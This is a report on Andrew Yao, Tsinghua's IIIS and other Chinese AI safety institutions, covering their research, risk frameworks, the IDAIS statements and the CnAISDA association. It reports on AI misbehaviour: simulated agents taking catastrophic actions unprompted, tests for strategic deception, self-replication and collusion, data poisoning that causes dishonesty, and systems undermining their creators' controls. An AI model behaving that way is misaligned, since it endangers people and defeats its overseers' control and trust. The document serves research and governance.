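# Tsinghua's IIIS and Andrew Yao among China's AI safety institutions

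## What are IIIS and the other Chinese AI safety bodies, and what does each do?

The Institute for Interdisciplinary Information Sciences (IIIS) is a research and teaching institute at Tsinghua University in Beijing. Its dean, Andrew Chi-Chih Yao, won the 2000 Turing Award, the highest honour in computer science. He is also one of the most outspoken Chinese scientists on severe risks from artificial intelligence (AI), so IIIS comes up in discussions of AI safety, the effort to keep AI systems from causing serious harm through accidents, misuse or loss of human control.

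Several other Chinese institutions also work on AI safety. The Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence (BAAI) and the Shanghai Artificial Intelligence Laboratory (Shanghai AI Lab) are state-backed laboratories that build large models. The Institute for AI International Governance (I-AIIG) is a policy institute, also at Tsinghua. Concordia AI is a Beijing social enterprise. The China AI Safety and Development Association (CnAISDA) began in February 2025. The Carnegie Endowment (2025) describes it as a coalition of existing institutions with no apparent capacity to test models itself.

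### IIIS and the College of AI

Yao returned to China in 2004 after almost 40 years in the United States, according to The Star's *A 75-year-old Harvard grad is propelling China's AI ambitions*. A year later he started the Yao Class, an elite undergraduate programme in computer science. Tsinghua inaugurated IIIS on 15 January 2011, together with a Center for Quantum Information (Tsinghua University, 2011), and Yao has led IIIS from the start.

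Teaching is a large part of the institute's work. Tsinghua University reports that by January 2024, IIIS had trained more than 600 undergraduates, 167 PhDs and 85 master's students, and over 60 alumni were teaching at leading universities abroad. The institute's research covers computer science, quantum information and AI, with applications in fields such as finance and healthcare. The university's longer list of the institute's AI topics runs from algorithm theory and reinforcement learning to autonomous driving and secure computation (methods for computing on data without revealing it), but neither description includes AI safety.

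IIIS has published little AI safety research. The clearest example is a February 2025 paper, *Nuclear Deployed* (Xu, Li and colleagues, 2025), which studied whether AI agents would take catastrophic actions when left to make decisions alone. Developers usually train language models to be helpful, harmless and honest, and these goals can conflict. In a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear scenario, an agent may have to choose between completing its job and avoiding a disaster. The researchers built a three-stage test around such conflicts and ran 14,400 simulations on 12 advanced models. They found that some agents took the catastrophic action without anyone steering them towards it, and that stronger reasoning often made this more likely. The results are evidence of how models behave under pressure in simulations, but weaker evidence of how they would behave in a real deployment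 with other checks around them.

Rongwu Xu, Xiaojian Li, Shuo Chen and Wei Xu wrote the paper. Their affiliations are IIIS, Tsinghua's College of AI and the Shanghai Qi Zhi Institute, a research institute associated with Yao. Rongwu Xu and Wei Xu had also worked together on an earlier safety paper, *Course-Correction* (Xu, Cai et al., 2024). It introduced C2-Eval, a benchmark that measures whether a model can steer away from harmful text on its own, and used synthetic preference data to make models better at it. Its byline lists only "Tsinghua University", not IIIS, alongside Alibaba, Ant Group and two other universities. Wei Xu works at IIIS, so whether the paper counts as the institute's work depends on whether one goes by where its authors work or by the affiliations it lists. Yao is not an author of either paper.

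Yao is also dean of the College of AI, which Tsinghua established in April 2024. Tsinghua University's *Tsinghua experts and global AI leaders sign the IDAIS London Declaration*, posted on the IIIS website on 3 June 2026, still lists him as dean of both IIIS and the College. In *Message From Dean*, a May 2025 speech, Yao recalled that the College started from scratch and first appointed adjunct professors from elsewhere in the university. Shared staff may be one reason a paper can list both IIIS and the College.

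The College is more explicitly interested in safety than IIIS is. Tsinghua University lists "AI security governance" among the College's interdisciplinary fields and "AI safety theory" among the areas it plans to deepen. Some research reflects this interest. Yinpeng Dong's *STAIR* makes a model reason deliberately about safety before it answers. It combines training in structured reasoning with a tree search, which explores many lines of thought and uses safety as a criterion for choosing among them. Dong's group used the method to produce RealSafe-R1, a safer version of the Chinese model DeepSeek R1, and reported no loss of performance. In March 2026 Yao and other College staff also discussed safety with a delegation from the Safe AI Forum. The forum organises the International Dialogues on AI Safety (IDAIS), a series of meetings between Chinese and Western scientists that Yao co-founded.

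### One word for safety and security

"Security governance" and "safety theory" look like different subjects in English, but Chinese normally uses the same word, *anquan* (安全), for both "security" and "safety". Concordia AI's *The State of AI Safety in China* (2024) uses "AI safety" to mean protection against broadly harmful consequences such as accidents and misuse, and "AI security" to mean protection of the AI system itself from attack or compromise. Where the meaning of "AI *anquan*" is unclear, Concordia translates it as "AI safety/security".

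This makes any count of who works on AI safety in China depend on the definition used. IIIS has a long-standing programme in secure computation, which is *anquan* work in the broad sense, but only a paper or two that count in the narrow sense. Concordia uses the narrow sense and excludes data security and the protection of model weights (the numbers that make up a trained model). It still includes research on AI-assisted cyberattacks and on models' resistance to adversarial attack, because these bear on both safety and security.

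*Chinese AI Safety Institute Counterparts*, from the think tank Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), points out that an official Chinese technical standard for generative AI includes tests for political control over what models produce. A Chinese organisation can therefore do a great deal of "AI *anquan*" testing that has nothing to do with catastrophic risk. China Media Project's *How China Sees AI Safety* (2025) goes further and argues that key parts of the state's idea of AI safety are unsafe by the standards of freer societies. Whether or not that argument is right, a programme's name is poor evidence of its content, and it is better to look at what each body has tested, written or organised.

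### Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence

BAAI is a government-backed research institute that develops advanced AI. It runs an evaluation platform called FlagEval, which includes some safety tests, and its senior figures Huang Tiejun and Zhang Hongjiang have voiced concern about extreme risks. IAPS judged in 2024 that BAAI's most significant contribution to safety was probably bringing people together across borders.

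The main venue is BAAI's annual conference. In 2023 and 2024 the programme included a forum on AI safety, where Chinese scientists spoke alongside foreign researchers such as Stuart Russell and Victoria Krakovna. Because the conference covers AI generally, people who came for model development could also hear the case for worrying about it.

BAAI has also taken part in model testing with a foreign government. It was the Chinese partner in a red-teaming exercise that Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA) ran in November and December 2024 with institutes from nine Asia-Pacific countries. In red-teaming, people deliberately try to draw bad outputs from a model. The partners helped IMDA find experts in fields such as linguistics and sociology, who first defined what harmful stereotypes look like in their own countries and then tried to elicit them from four models in English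 and a local language. According to IMDA's *Singapore AI Safety Red Teaming Challenge Evaluation Report* (2025), the 54 experts who came to Singapore made 1,335 successful attempts, 86.1% of them within a single exchange.

The exercise was called "AI safety", but it tested for cultural bias. It did not cover weapons, cyberattacks or loss of control, and none of the four models came from a Chinese developer. It is decent evidence that BAAI can work with foreign testers on a shared method, but it provides little evidence about whether BAAI can assess catastrophic risk.

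Such cooperation has since become harder. In March 2025 the United States added to its Entity List BAAI, the Chinese laboratory with perhaps the best record of hosting foreign safety researchers. The list bars organisations under US jurisdiction from trading with a listed body or transferring technology to it, and the US government generally justifies listings by citing ties to foreign military activity. AI Frontiers' *Is China Serious About AI Safety?* notes that the list does not forbid non-commercial contact, but the boundaries are unclear for a technical topic like AI, which will probably discourage American researchers from even permitted contact.

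### Shanghai AI Laboratory

Shanghai AI Lab does the most technical safety work of the five bodies. It is a government-backed research institution. According to *Chinese AISI Counterparts*, the full version of the IAPS study, its main purpose is to support the Chinese AI industry and contribute technical breakthroughs. Safety was not its stated focus in 2024, but IAPS identified it as one of the most promising Chinese partners for foreign AI safety institutes (government-backed bodies that try to reduce risks from AI, often by testing advanced models). Its director, Zhou Bowen, has spoken publicly about severe risks, including loss of control.

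One of the Lab's early contributions was SALAD-Bench, a 2024 safety benchmark that gives every language model the same questions so that their results can be compared. It sorts the questions into a hierarchy of risks. Some cover ordinary toxic content, while more than 200, by Concordia's count, cover risks such as biological and chemical harms, cyberattack, malware and psychological manipulation. The Lab also published FLAMES, which checks a model's answers against common standards of harmlessness and against Chinese values such as harmony. Both tests assess only written answers to questions, so they can't reveal much about a model that uses tools over many steps.

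The Lab's later work goes some way towards filling that gap. In July 2025 Shanghai AI Lab and Concordia AI published the Frontier AI Risk Management Framework, a process for monitoring and managing the risks of the most capable models. The framework uses two kinds of threshold. A red line marks an intolerable level of risk, and a yellow line gives early warning before it. The thresholds divide models into zones:

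- In the green zone, a developer can deploy the model as normal and keep monitoring it.
- In the yellow zone, the developer must strengthen its safeguards and control the deployment.
- In the red zone, the developer should suspend development, deployment or both.

The two organisations then applied the framework to more than 20 Chinese and foreign models across seven risk areas: cyber offence, biological and chemical risks, persuasion, uncontrolled AI research and development, strategic deception, self-replication, and collusion between AI systems. No model crossed a red line, though some were in the yellow zone. These results cover models from mid-2025 and are not evidence that today's models are safe. A 2026 round of tests added 17 complex cyber offence scenarios and showed that contaminating just 1 to 5% of a model's data could make it dishonest in unrelated areas.

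AI Frontiers reports that the Lab used Inspect, the evaluation software of the UK's AI Security Institute. It also reports that Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark saw a convergence with British and American testing in both the risks covered and the techniques used. Chinese evaluators had previously paid limited attention to risks such as strategic deception. AI Frontiers still describes the Chinese work as far less mature than that of the US and UK. The framework the Lab wrote for itself also does not bind other organizations.

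Standards could change that last point. On 20 March 2026 TC260, the committee that writes China's main national standards on AI safety, announced a dedicated AI Safety Working Group, chaired by Zhou Bowen. Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #26* lists the four vice-chairs, who come from the national cybersecurity emergency team, a think tank of the industry ministry, a research institute of the Ministry of Public Security and the country's information security evaluation centre. The group thus brings together both meanings of *anquan*, safety and security. At its first meeting, on 31 March, Zhou called for "anticipating frontier risks in advance" and for countries to explore recognising one another's test results. The priorities that TC260 published days later were more immediate: agent safety and guardrails, data security, human-like chatbots and the grading of applications by risk. TC260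 has since issued a 90-page study of the risks of AI agents, which Concordia AI's *China bans AI partners for minors and lays out AI agent threats* summarises. The 2026 priorities did not list loss of control as a separate item, so it is unclear how far Zhou's concern with frontier risks will shape the standards.

### Institute for AI International Governance

I-AIIG is a research institute within Tsinghua that studies AI policy and does not test models. Its influence comes largely from its leaders. Xue Lan, its dean, advises China's State Council, and Fu Ying, its honorary chair, is a former vice minister of foreign affairs. Although the institute is not a government office, few Chinese academic bodies are likely to have more direct access to policymakers.

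I-AIIG is best known for its annual International AI Cooperation and Governance Forum, which brings together scholars, officials, companies and international organisations. The 2023 forum included a session on the safety of advanced AI, and the 2025 forum opened at the University of Melbourne. I-AIIG staff also join "track II" dialogues, unofficial meetings where experts can explore ideas that diplomats can't yet discuss. Severe risk is one of the institute's many topics, and much of its output beyond the forum and dialogues, as Tsinghua University presents it, concerns development: shared AI infrastructure, youth competitions built around the UN's Sustainable Development Goals, and a joint hub with the United Nations University.

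Xue himself was more pointed in a July 2026 interview with *People's Daily*, which Pekingnology translated. He sorted AI risks into misuse, loss of control and wider effects on society, and called loss of control the most concerning. He said humanity must keep ultimate control over AI systems, and that a cycle of AI self-improvement without human engineers "is a stage that must be avoided". He also co-wrote *Managing Extreme AI Risks amid Rapid Progress*, a 2024 article in *Science*. These are Xue's positions, not the official line of I-AIIG or Tsinghua, just as Yao's warnings are not a research programme at IIIS.

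### Concordia AI

Unlike the other bodies, Concordia AI is neither a state laboratory nor part of a university. Its chief executive, Brian Tse, runs it from Beijing. It still works closely with official institutions. Besides the framework with Shanghai AI Lab, it has worked with the industry ministry's think tank to collect examples of good safety practice from companies. It holds a safety forum at the World AI Conference in Shanghai and publishes a newsletter and the *State of AI Safety in China* reports. It also helps to organise international workshops, including one on preparing for AI-driven crises, held alongside the Munich Security Conference in early 2026.

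More recently it has begun to test models. Its Frontier AI Risk Monitoring Platform tracks models from 15 leading developers, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and DeepSeek, in four areas: cyber offence, biological risks, chemical risks and loss of control. Tests of what each model could help someone do produce a capability score, and tests of behaviour such as refusal and honesty produce a safety score. The concern is with models that score high on capability and low on safety.

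Concordia published the first results, for the third quarter of 2025, in *10 key insights from the Frontier AI Risk Monitoring*. Over the previous year the highest risk index had risen by 31% for cyber offence, 38% for biological risks, 17% for chemical risks and 50% for loss of control. Models built to reason step by step were much more capable than others but only about as safe. On one set of harmful biology questions, only 40% of models refused more than four-fifths of the prompts.

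Concordia's loss-of-control figure relies on honesty, which is a sensible but indirect measure. Concordia treats honesty as an early warning because a dishonest model may misrepresent its abilities or intentions. Most models scored badly on it, but none was observed escaping control.

The trend has since worsened. In its report for the first quarter of 2026, Concordia AI said that safeguards against misuse had improved while safety against loss of control had stagnated. Concordia AI launched version 2.0 of the platform on 19 July 2026, and in August it reported that risk indices had risen severalfold and that several models had crossed a key threshold. It is unusual in China for a small organisation outside the state to regularly publish such comparisons, with Chinese and American models on one scale. The company describes the platform as the country's first to focus on catastrophic risks.

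### The five bodies compared

| Body | Type | Main work | Tests models? | Advises on policy? | Convenes experts? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| IIIS | Tsinghua research and teaching institute | Computer science, quantum information, AI | Only in occasional research papers | Not a main activity | Not a main activity on safety |
| BAAI | State-backed laboratory | AI development | Yes, with FlagEval | Some work on standards | Yes, at its annual conference |
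| Shanghai AI Lab | State-backed laboratory | AI development and evaluation | Yes, the most extensively of the five | Yes, mainly through standards | Some |
| I-AIIG | Tsinghua policy institute | Research on AI governance | No | Yes | Yes, at its annual forum |
| Concordia AI | Social enterprise | AI safety research, testing and advice | Yes, with its monitoring platform | Yes | Yes, at forums and workshops |

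## How are Yao and IIIS linked to the other bodies?

Most of the links are through Yao. He chairs a committee at I-AIIG, heads the Shanghai Qi Zhi Institute, and has signed joint statements alongside people from BAAI, Shanghai AI Lab, I-AIIG and Concordia AI. IIIS's clearest institutional tie is with Qi Zhi, because the two share staff. Tsinghua is mostly linked as an employer, since several of the people involved work in different institutes there.

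### Posts at I-AIIG and the Shanghai Qi Zhi Institute

Yao chairs I-AIIG's Academic Committee, according to Tsinghua University's *Andrew Chi-Chih Yao*, his profile on the I-AIIG website. He holds the post as an individual, so it doesn't show that IIIS and I-AIIG are partners, although both belong to Tsinghua. Tsinghua University's *Academic Members* also lists Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at the University of California, Berkeley, and his membership likewise doesn't imply that his department works with I-AIIG.

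There may be other personal links. Tsinghua University's *Research Fellows* lists a Xu Wei and a Zhou Bowen among the I-AIIG fellows. A vice dean of IIIS is also named Xu Wei, and the director of Shanghai AI Lab is also named Zhou Bowen, but the names alone don't establish that they are the same people.

The connection with Qi Zhi is closer. Yao set up the institute between 2018 and 2020, along with three others elsewhere in China, to do fundamental research inspired by AI. He is its dean, and it shares his Chinese given name, Qizhi. At least two other people work at both institutes. Xu Wei, the IIIS vice dean and a co-author of *Nuclear Deployed*, and He Tianxing, an assistant professor at IIIS, are both principal investigators at Qi Zhi. The shared staff and the joint paper are good evidence that the institutes work together, but not that IIIS runs Qi Zhi. The career history in *姚期智*, Yao's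 profile on Tsinghua's IIIS website, includes his two Tsinghua deanships but not his posts at Qi Zhi or I-AIIG.

### The International Dialogues on AI Safety

Yao founded IDAIS in October 2023 with Russell, Zhang Ya-Qin and Yoshua Bengio, a Canadian computer scientist and Turing Award winner. Zhang, a former president of the technology company Baidu, was the founding dean of Tsinghua's Institute for AI Industry Research. Yao and Zhang both work at Tsinghua, but they founded the series as individuals. The Safe AI Forum, which organises it, takes no money from corporate AI laboratories, according to *International Dialogues on AI Safety*.

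The table lists the hosts of the first four meetings and the people from the Chinese bodies who signed the resulting statements. The affiliations come from IDAIS's *Bringing together senior scientists from around the world to mitigate extreme risks*.

| Meeting | Hosts and partners | Signatories from IIIS and Qi Zhi | Signatories from the other bodies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Oxford, October 2023 | Center for Human-Compatible AI, FAR AI, Ditchley Foundation | Yao | Zhang Hongjiang (BAAI) |
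| Beijing, March 2024 | Safe AI Forum, BAAI | Yao | Zhang Hongjiang, Huang Tiejun, Wang Zhongyuan (BAAI); Xue Lan (I-AIIG) |
| Venice, September 2024 | Safe AI Forum, Berggruen Institute | Yao, He Tianxing | Zhang Hongjiang, Wang Zhongyuan (BAAI); Lu Chaochao, Yang Chao (Shanghai AI Lab); Xue Lan (I-AIIG) |
| Shanghai, July 2025 | Safe AI Forum, Qi Zhi, Shanghai AI Lab | Yao, Xu Wei, He Tianxing | Lu Chaochao, Fu Jie (Shanghai AI Lab); Xue Lan (I-AIIG); Brian Tse (Concordia AI) |

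The first meeting took place at Ditchley Park, near Oxford. ITU's *The Annual AI Governance Report 2025* (2025) dates it to 18–20 October, and the organisers published the statement on 31 October, just before the UK's AI Safety Summit. The signatories wrote that AI "may pose an existential risk to humanity in the coming decades". According to CHAI's *Prominent AI Scientists from China and the West Propose Joint Strategy* (2023), they wanted governments to register every model above a certain capability level and to require independent audits of frontier developers. If a system crossed an agreed red line, its operators would have to shut down every copy. They also asked leading developers to spend at least a third of their AI research budgets on safety.

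Part of this would have been familiar in China. Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #4* noted that the country already had algorithm registration and security reviews, but that these did not focus on frontier AI safety.

**Beijing.** The Oxford signatories had asked for red lines without defining them. Five months later, at a meeting held with BAAI, the scientists proposed five. They wanted to prohibit the development of AI systems that can:

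- copy or improve themselves autonomously;
- seek power;
- deceive their creators;
- help people build weapons of mass destruction;
- conduct cyberattacks.

On the second day, the scientists presented the proposal to senior Chinese officials and chief executives. According to *Scientists Call For International Cooperation on AI Red Lines* (2024), the officials "expressed enthusiasm". That is the organisers' own account, and expressing enthusiasm did not commit the officials to any rule. Shanghai AI Lab's 2025 risk framework covers several of the same dangers, including self-replication, deception and cyber offence. The overlap suggests shared concerns but doesn't show that the Beijing list influenced the framework.

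**Venice.** The third meeting dealt with how to enforce such limits. The signatories described AI safety as a "global public good" and proposed international agreements for handling AI emergencies. Developers would have to show their own governments that their systems would not cross red lines such as those from the Beijing meeting. Noema's *AI Safety Is A Global Public Good* includes one possible incentive: countries could make market access conditional on meeting global standards. The scientists also called for more research on verification, so that states could check safety claims by developers or other states.

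**Shanghai.** The 2025 meeting concentrated on AI systems that deceive people and escape their control. Its statement, the Shanghai Consensus, contains three requests:

- Governments should require developers to test advanced models and monitor them before and after release.
- Countries should agree on red lines for AI behaviour that outsiders can verify, with an international body to coordinate standards.
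- Researchers should develop systems that are safe by design, so that safety is not something to add afterwards.

Most of this repeated earlier statements, but Concordia AI's *Special Edition* identified one real change. Earlier statements had placed the risks largely in the future, while the Shanghai signatories wrote that some existing systems already showed both the ability and the tendency to undermine their creators' controls.

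**London.** The fifth meeting, held at the Royal Society on 17–19 April 2026, shifted the focus from AI systems that escape control to people who misuse AI. The Safe AI Forum hosted it with Oxford's Martin AI Governance Initiative. Tsinghua University's *Yoshua Bengio、姚期智、张亚勤:防范人工智能驱动的攻击行为对社会造成大范围危害* (2026) reproduces the London Declaration in English and Chinese. Yao and the other three founders signed the declaration.

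The signatories warned that within a year, people or groups with minimal capacity would gain some cyberattack capabilities that had previously required a state. They wrote that some damage was now likely because preparation had lagged. They recommended that governments and developers agree on thresholds of cyber capability. A model that reached a threshold would have to be tested, and its developer might have to delay the release while others fixed the weaknesses it could exploit. They wanted a legal compact for this, not just voluntary promises. They thought delay was especially important for open-weight models, because developers can't recall weights they have published.

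They expected biological misuse to follow more slowly. They wrote that in two years, frontier models had gone from well below PhD-level experts to above them at answering open-ended questions, writing laboratory protocols and solving problems in experiments. Their proposals included removing dangerous biological knowledge from the training data of open-weight models and requiring DNA synthesis suppliers to check orders for dangerous sequences. The signatories said the United States and China had a particular responsibility for coordinating all this.

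Yao, a cryptographer, had already worked on DNA screening. His publication list includes a 2024 paper by Carsten Baum and colleagues on a system for screening DNA synthesis worldwide, verifiably and privately. Most of the other recent papers on the list are about mathematical reasoning and theorem proving.

### Yao's own views

Yao puts the danger more bluntly than the joint statements do. At the 2024 World AI Conference in Shanghai, he compared advanced AI to a new species many times more powerful than humans. "If we don't do anything, we are going to be eliminated," he said, adding that there was "absolutely no question about it". *How Some of China's Top AI Thinkers Built Their Own AI* (Singer, Elmgren and Guest, 2025) quotes the remarks at length. Yao thought the destruction could come from the nature of the machines or from malicious people.

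A year later he gave a more technical reason for concern. Jin (2025), in *AI's Rapid Rise Demands Urgent Global Control, Chinese Turing Laureate Says*, reports Yao's view that artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI with broadly human-level abilities or better, is arriving faster than expected, and that AI lacks the theoretical guarantees of traditional algorithm design. Researchers in Yao's field can often prove that an algorithm will give the right answer, or that an attacker can't break a code within a certain number of steps, but nobody can offer a comparable proof that a large AI model will behave safely.

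This is a good argument for caution, but it supports less than Yao claimed in 2024. Without a guarantee, nobody can rule out disaster, but that doesn't make disaster certain or even likely. Yao was also more hopeful in the 2025 interview, saying that people around the world could live better lives if governments and developers handled safety well, and that Shanghai could become one of the world's most important centres for AI safety governance.

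Yao's most prominent publication on AI safety is *Managing Extreme AI Risks amid Rapid Progress*. An earlier version appeared in October 2023 with 24 authors, four of whom Concordia AI identified as notable Chinese thinkers: Yao, Xue Lan, Zhang Ya-Qin and the political scientist Gao Qiqi. *Science* published the article in May 2024. The paper argues that future autonomous systems might adopt harmful goals, deceive people and gain influence until humans could no longer regain control. Like the Oxford statement, the 2023 version called for a third of research budgets to go to safety work and for frontier models to be registered. It also called on governments to test those models for dangerous capabilities.

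Three of these four authors each led a different institute at Tsinghua. The article is a policy argument, not a report of experiments, so it shows that Yao and Xue agree on the problem and on some remedies, but not that IIIS and I-AIIG have a joint research programme.

Yao has the standing to put these views to powerful people. In 2024 Xi Jinping sent him a public letter, which Singer and colleagues describe as praise for his scientific work. In July 2025 Yao, Geoffrey Hinton and two former technology executives met Chen Jining, Shanghai's party secretary and a member of the Politburo. Concordia AI notes that the official account of the meeting does not specify which AI risks they discussed. Neither event is evidence that Yao has changed policy, and Xi's letter honouring his scientific work should not be treated as an endorsement of his views on extinction.

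### From shared signatures to cooperation

A signature on an IDAIS statement is good evidence that the person agreed with the text, but poor evidence of their employer's position. The IDAIS website's list of signatories for October 2023 now describes Yao as dean of Tsinghua's College of AI, which did not exist until April 2024. The organisers evidently use titles to identify people, not to record whom they represented at the time. Fu Ying, I-AIIG's honorary chair, is listed with no affiliation. Zhou Bowen attended the 2025 meeting, which his laboratory co-hosted, but is not listed as a signatory.

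Hosting is stronger evidence of a link, because an institution has to lend its name. BAAI hosted in 2024, and Qi Zhi and Shanghai AI Lab hosted together in 2025. IIIS is not a named host of any of the five meetings. Even when the Safe AI Forum's chief executive, Fynn Heide, led a visit to Tsinghua in March 2026, it was to the College of AI rather than IIIS, according to the university.

The 2025 signatures are the best evidence that concern at IIIS extends beyond its dean, since a vice dean and an assistant professor signed too. But all three also hold posts at Qi Zhi, so they may have taken part mainly as hosts.

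Agreement also doesn't produce funding or research by itself. In January 2024, Kwan Yee Ng of Concordia AI told Sixth Tone, for its article *AI Is Taking Off in China. So Are Worries About Its Future*, that Chinese and foreign scientists already seemed to agree on the importance of AGI risks and that the next step was probably "concrete action". By then, Yao and Xue had called for a third of AI research funding to go to safety, but Concordia had found no major state investment in safety research in China.

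Joint research is much stronger evidence of institutional cooperation than a shared statement. Shanghai AI Lab and Concordia AI worked together on their risk framework and the tests that followed, and IIIS worked with Qi Zhi on *Nuclear Deployed*. The IDAIS record documents no research project between IIIS and BAAI, Shanghai AI Lab or Concordia AI, though individual researchers may have written papers together outside IDAIS.

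## What part do Yao and IIIS play in the China AI Safety and Development Association?

CnAISDA has institutions as members, whereas an IDAIS signature commits only the person who signs. Yao called publicly for a Chinese AI safety institute seven months before the association's launch, spoke at the launch and is still one of its best-known figures. Xu Wei, the vice dean of IIIS, is listed among its leaders. Tsinghua joined as a university, so IIIS is not a separate member, but IIIS co-hosted one of the association's workshops in July 2026.

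### From Bletchley to Paris

The model for the association came from abroad. In November 2023 the UK held the first AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park and, despite some controversy, invited China. A Chinese vice minister led the delegation, and China signed the summit's declaration on AI risks. The British and American governments also announced the first two AI safety institutes there. *How Some of China's Top AI Thinkers Built Their Own AI Safety Institute* (Singer, Elmgren and Guest, 2025) argues that this gave a small group of well-connected Chinese experts the motive to set up a counterpart.

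At BAAI's conference in June 2024, several Chinese panellists responded warmly when the MIT physicist Max Tegmark raised the idea of a Chinese AI safety institute. Elmgren and Guest report in *Where's China's AI Safety Institute?* that in July, Yao and Zhang Ya-Qin publicly urged China to found one and join the growing international network.

The same month, the Communist Party adopted the goal of an "AI safety supervision and regulation system" at its Third Plenum, a meeting that sets economic and social policy for the next five years. Some observers took this as a hint that an institute would be created. The decision didn't specify which risks the party had in mind, though, and the official explanation mentioned jobs, privacy and "the norms of international relations".

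Rival groups in Beijing and Shanghai then competed for the role, and each city set up its own body in 2024. Beijing's was the Beijing Institute of AI Safety and Governance, which shortened its name to Beijing-AISI and hosted the UK institute for a meeting that October. Its director is Zeng Yi, a professor at the Chinese Academy of Sciences who has warned the UN Security Council about extinction risks from AI. In a speech at the UN in September 2024, Zeng showed a slide with the name "China AI Development and Safety Research Network", the literal translation of CnAISDA's Chinese name. This was five months before CnAISDA's launch, but it's unclear whether Zeng's network and the later association were the same project.

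In November 2024 the international network of AI safety institutes held its first meeting in San Francisco. China was not among the ten founding members. Elmgren and Guest, writing that week, suggested that Beijing might fear copying a Western institution and then not being invited to join the network. They thought Yao would be a natural choice to run a Chinese institute.

CnAISDA debuted on 11 February 2025 at an official side event of the AI Action Summit in Paris. Xue Lan's I-AIIG and Yao's Shanghai Qi Zhi Institute organised the event. According to I-AIIG's *"China AI Development and Safety Association" Successfully Hosted an Official Side Event* (2025), Xue chaired it and introduced the association as China's equivalent of an AI safety institute, which would represent the Chinese side in talks with institutes abroad.

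Yao spoke about DeepSeek's low-cost models, the growth of Chinese safety research teams and the need for international cooperation. He mentioned "risks and challenges", but in I-AIIG's summary he was much milder than he had been in Shanghai seven months earlier. That may be because he was helping to introduce a body that had to be acceptable to both the Chinese government and foreign governments.

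### Eight members, with Tsinghua at the centre

Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #19* sorts the eight founding members into three groups:

- **Universities and research institutes:** Tsinghua University, Peking University and the Institute of Automation of the Chinese Academy of Sciences.
- **State-backed laboratories:** BAAI, Shanghai AI Lab and the Shanghai Qi Zhi Institute.
- **Government-affiliated think tanks:** two bodies under the industry ministry, CCID (the China Center for Information Industry Development) and CAICT (the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology).

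CCID stands out for having little record in AI safety. Singer and colleagues suggest that it may provide administrative support, as it does for the semiconductor industry's association, or that it may represent the interests of industrial development.

IIIS is connected to CnAISDA through Tsinghua and through two people, Yao and Xu Wei. AI Frontiers names seven leading figures in CnAISDA, four of whom work at Tsinghua: Yao, Xu, Xue Lan and Fu Ying. The other three are Zhou Bowen of Shanghai AI Lab, Wei Kai of CAICT and Zeng Yi. Yao and Xu also hold posts at Qi Zhi, the Shanghai institute that Yao leads. Qi Zhi is a founding member of CnAISDA, but IIIS is not.

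None of this establishes a specific role for Yao or Xu. A few days before the launch, DigiChina's *What do we know about China's new AI safety institute?* (2025) noted that the association's website listed ten "experts" without specifying their roles, and that nobody had announced a director. Yao lends the group scientific prestige. Xu's role is more technical, and by 2026 he was presenting work on safety benchmarks at the association's workshop.

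The association's website didn't mention Fu Ying when Singer and colleagues looked in 2025, although she had done more than anyone to explain the association in public. She presented it at another event in Paris and in an article for the *South China Morning Post*, where she wrote that it had government support. In the same article she defended open-source AI against Yoshua Bengio, Yao's co-founder at IDAIS, who has warned that releasing powerful models openly could lead to catastrophe. Fu accepted that open-source models may be easier to misuse, but argued that their openness makes problems easier to find. Besides her honorary post at I-AIIG, she leads Tsinghua's Center for International Security and Strategy.

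The association's address and telephone number are both at Tsinghua, some of its leaders are from the university, and I-AIIG helped organise its launch. Together, these facts make a good case that Tsinghua is the association's centre, though the contact details alone might show only who handles its correspondence. Singer and colleagues reach the same view and think the Tsinghua figures could form a secretariat if CnAISDA ever creates one.

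Concordia AI is not a founding member of the association, and no AI company is either. Neither are Beijing-AISI and its Shanghai rival, although Zeng Yi takes part through the Chinese Academy of Sciences. Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities* lists I-AIIG as a member, but the official lists name only Tsinghua, so I-AIIG has the same formal status as IIIS.

### What the founders proposed

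At the Paris event, the association circulated a document with six proposals. The founders wanted the United Nations to be the main forum for AI governance, with safety institutes around the world sharing good practice and discussing common risks. They called for cooperation against the use of AI by terrorists and organised crime, more exchange of safety research and technical tools, and help for countries with less capacity to govern AI.

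The strongest proposal was for scientists and governments to agree on red lines and "early warning thresholds" for AI systems that could cause a catastrophe or threaten humanity's existence. Yao and Xue had signed statements in much the same terms at IDAIS. The Chinese version is a little weaker because it mentions early warning but not thresholds, the part a developer could fail to meet.

The word order of the name also differs between languages, with "safety" before "development" in English and after it in Chinese. Singer and colleagues think this may be deliberate, to emphasise safety to foreigners and development to people at home. Even in English, I-AIIG used both orders in its account of the launch.

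### The comparison with the UK institute

The UK AI Safety Institute, now the AI Security Institute, started with £50 million a year and more than 100 full-time staff. It tests advanced models, for example to see whether they could help a novice carry out a cyberattack, and studies how developers could show that a system is safe. In June 2025 Singer and colleagues found no sign that CnAISDA had its own staff, research teams, budget or testing programme, and its website was only in English.

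The UK is a demanding comparison, because Canada, France and India also spread the work across existing organisations. China had a particular reason to do so, since Beijing and Shanghai were both bidding and a network meant the government didn't have to choose between them. CnAISDA can also cite testing by Shanghai AI Lab, BAAI and CAICT. But a foreign institute that wants to run a joint test still has to work out which member to deal with, and whether the Chinese government would take that member's results seriously.

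CnAISDA is closer to the original British idea than some of the other networks in its attention to existential risk, which its founders included in their launch document in February 2025. France and India had not discussed the possibility of losing control of advanced AI when they announced their institutes a month earlier.

### A victory for worried scientists or a seat at the table?

Before the launch, DigiChina saw the association mainly as a way for China to join international discussions it had been absent from. Singer and colleagues agree that representation abroad is its main function, and that this is probably why the government supports it. They also call it a significant victory for a group of experts who had long warned about catastrophic risks.

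Both readings could be true, since the people who built CnAISDA and the officials who approved it may have wanted different things. Yao and Xue had warned about extreme risks before China had any institute to give them a platform, so their concern is hard to explain as a diplomatic pose. The government's motives are harder to judge, but CnAISDA's launch in Paris, its English-only website and its lack of power over Chinese developers all fit a body meant for diplomacy.

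The more important question is whether the experts' new standing has changed policy at home. Singer and colleagues saw a hopeful sign in the April 2025 study session on AI held by the Politburo, the party's top 24 officials. The official summary warned of "unprecedented risks and challenges" and called for systems of monitoring, risk warning and emergency response. CnAISDA's members may have influenced this. But the Third Plenum had called for a supervision system nine months earlier, before the association existed, so the party may just have been following a course it had already chosen.

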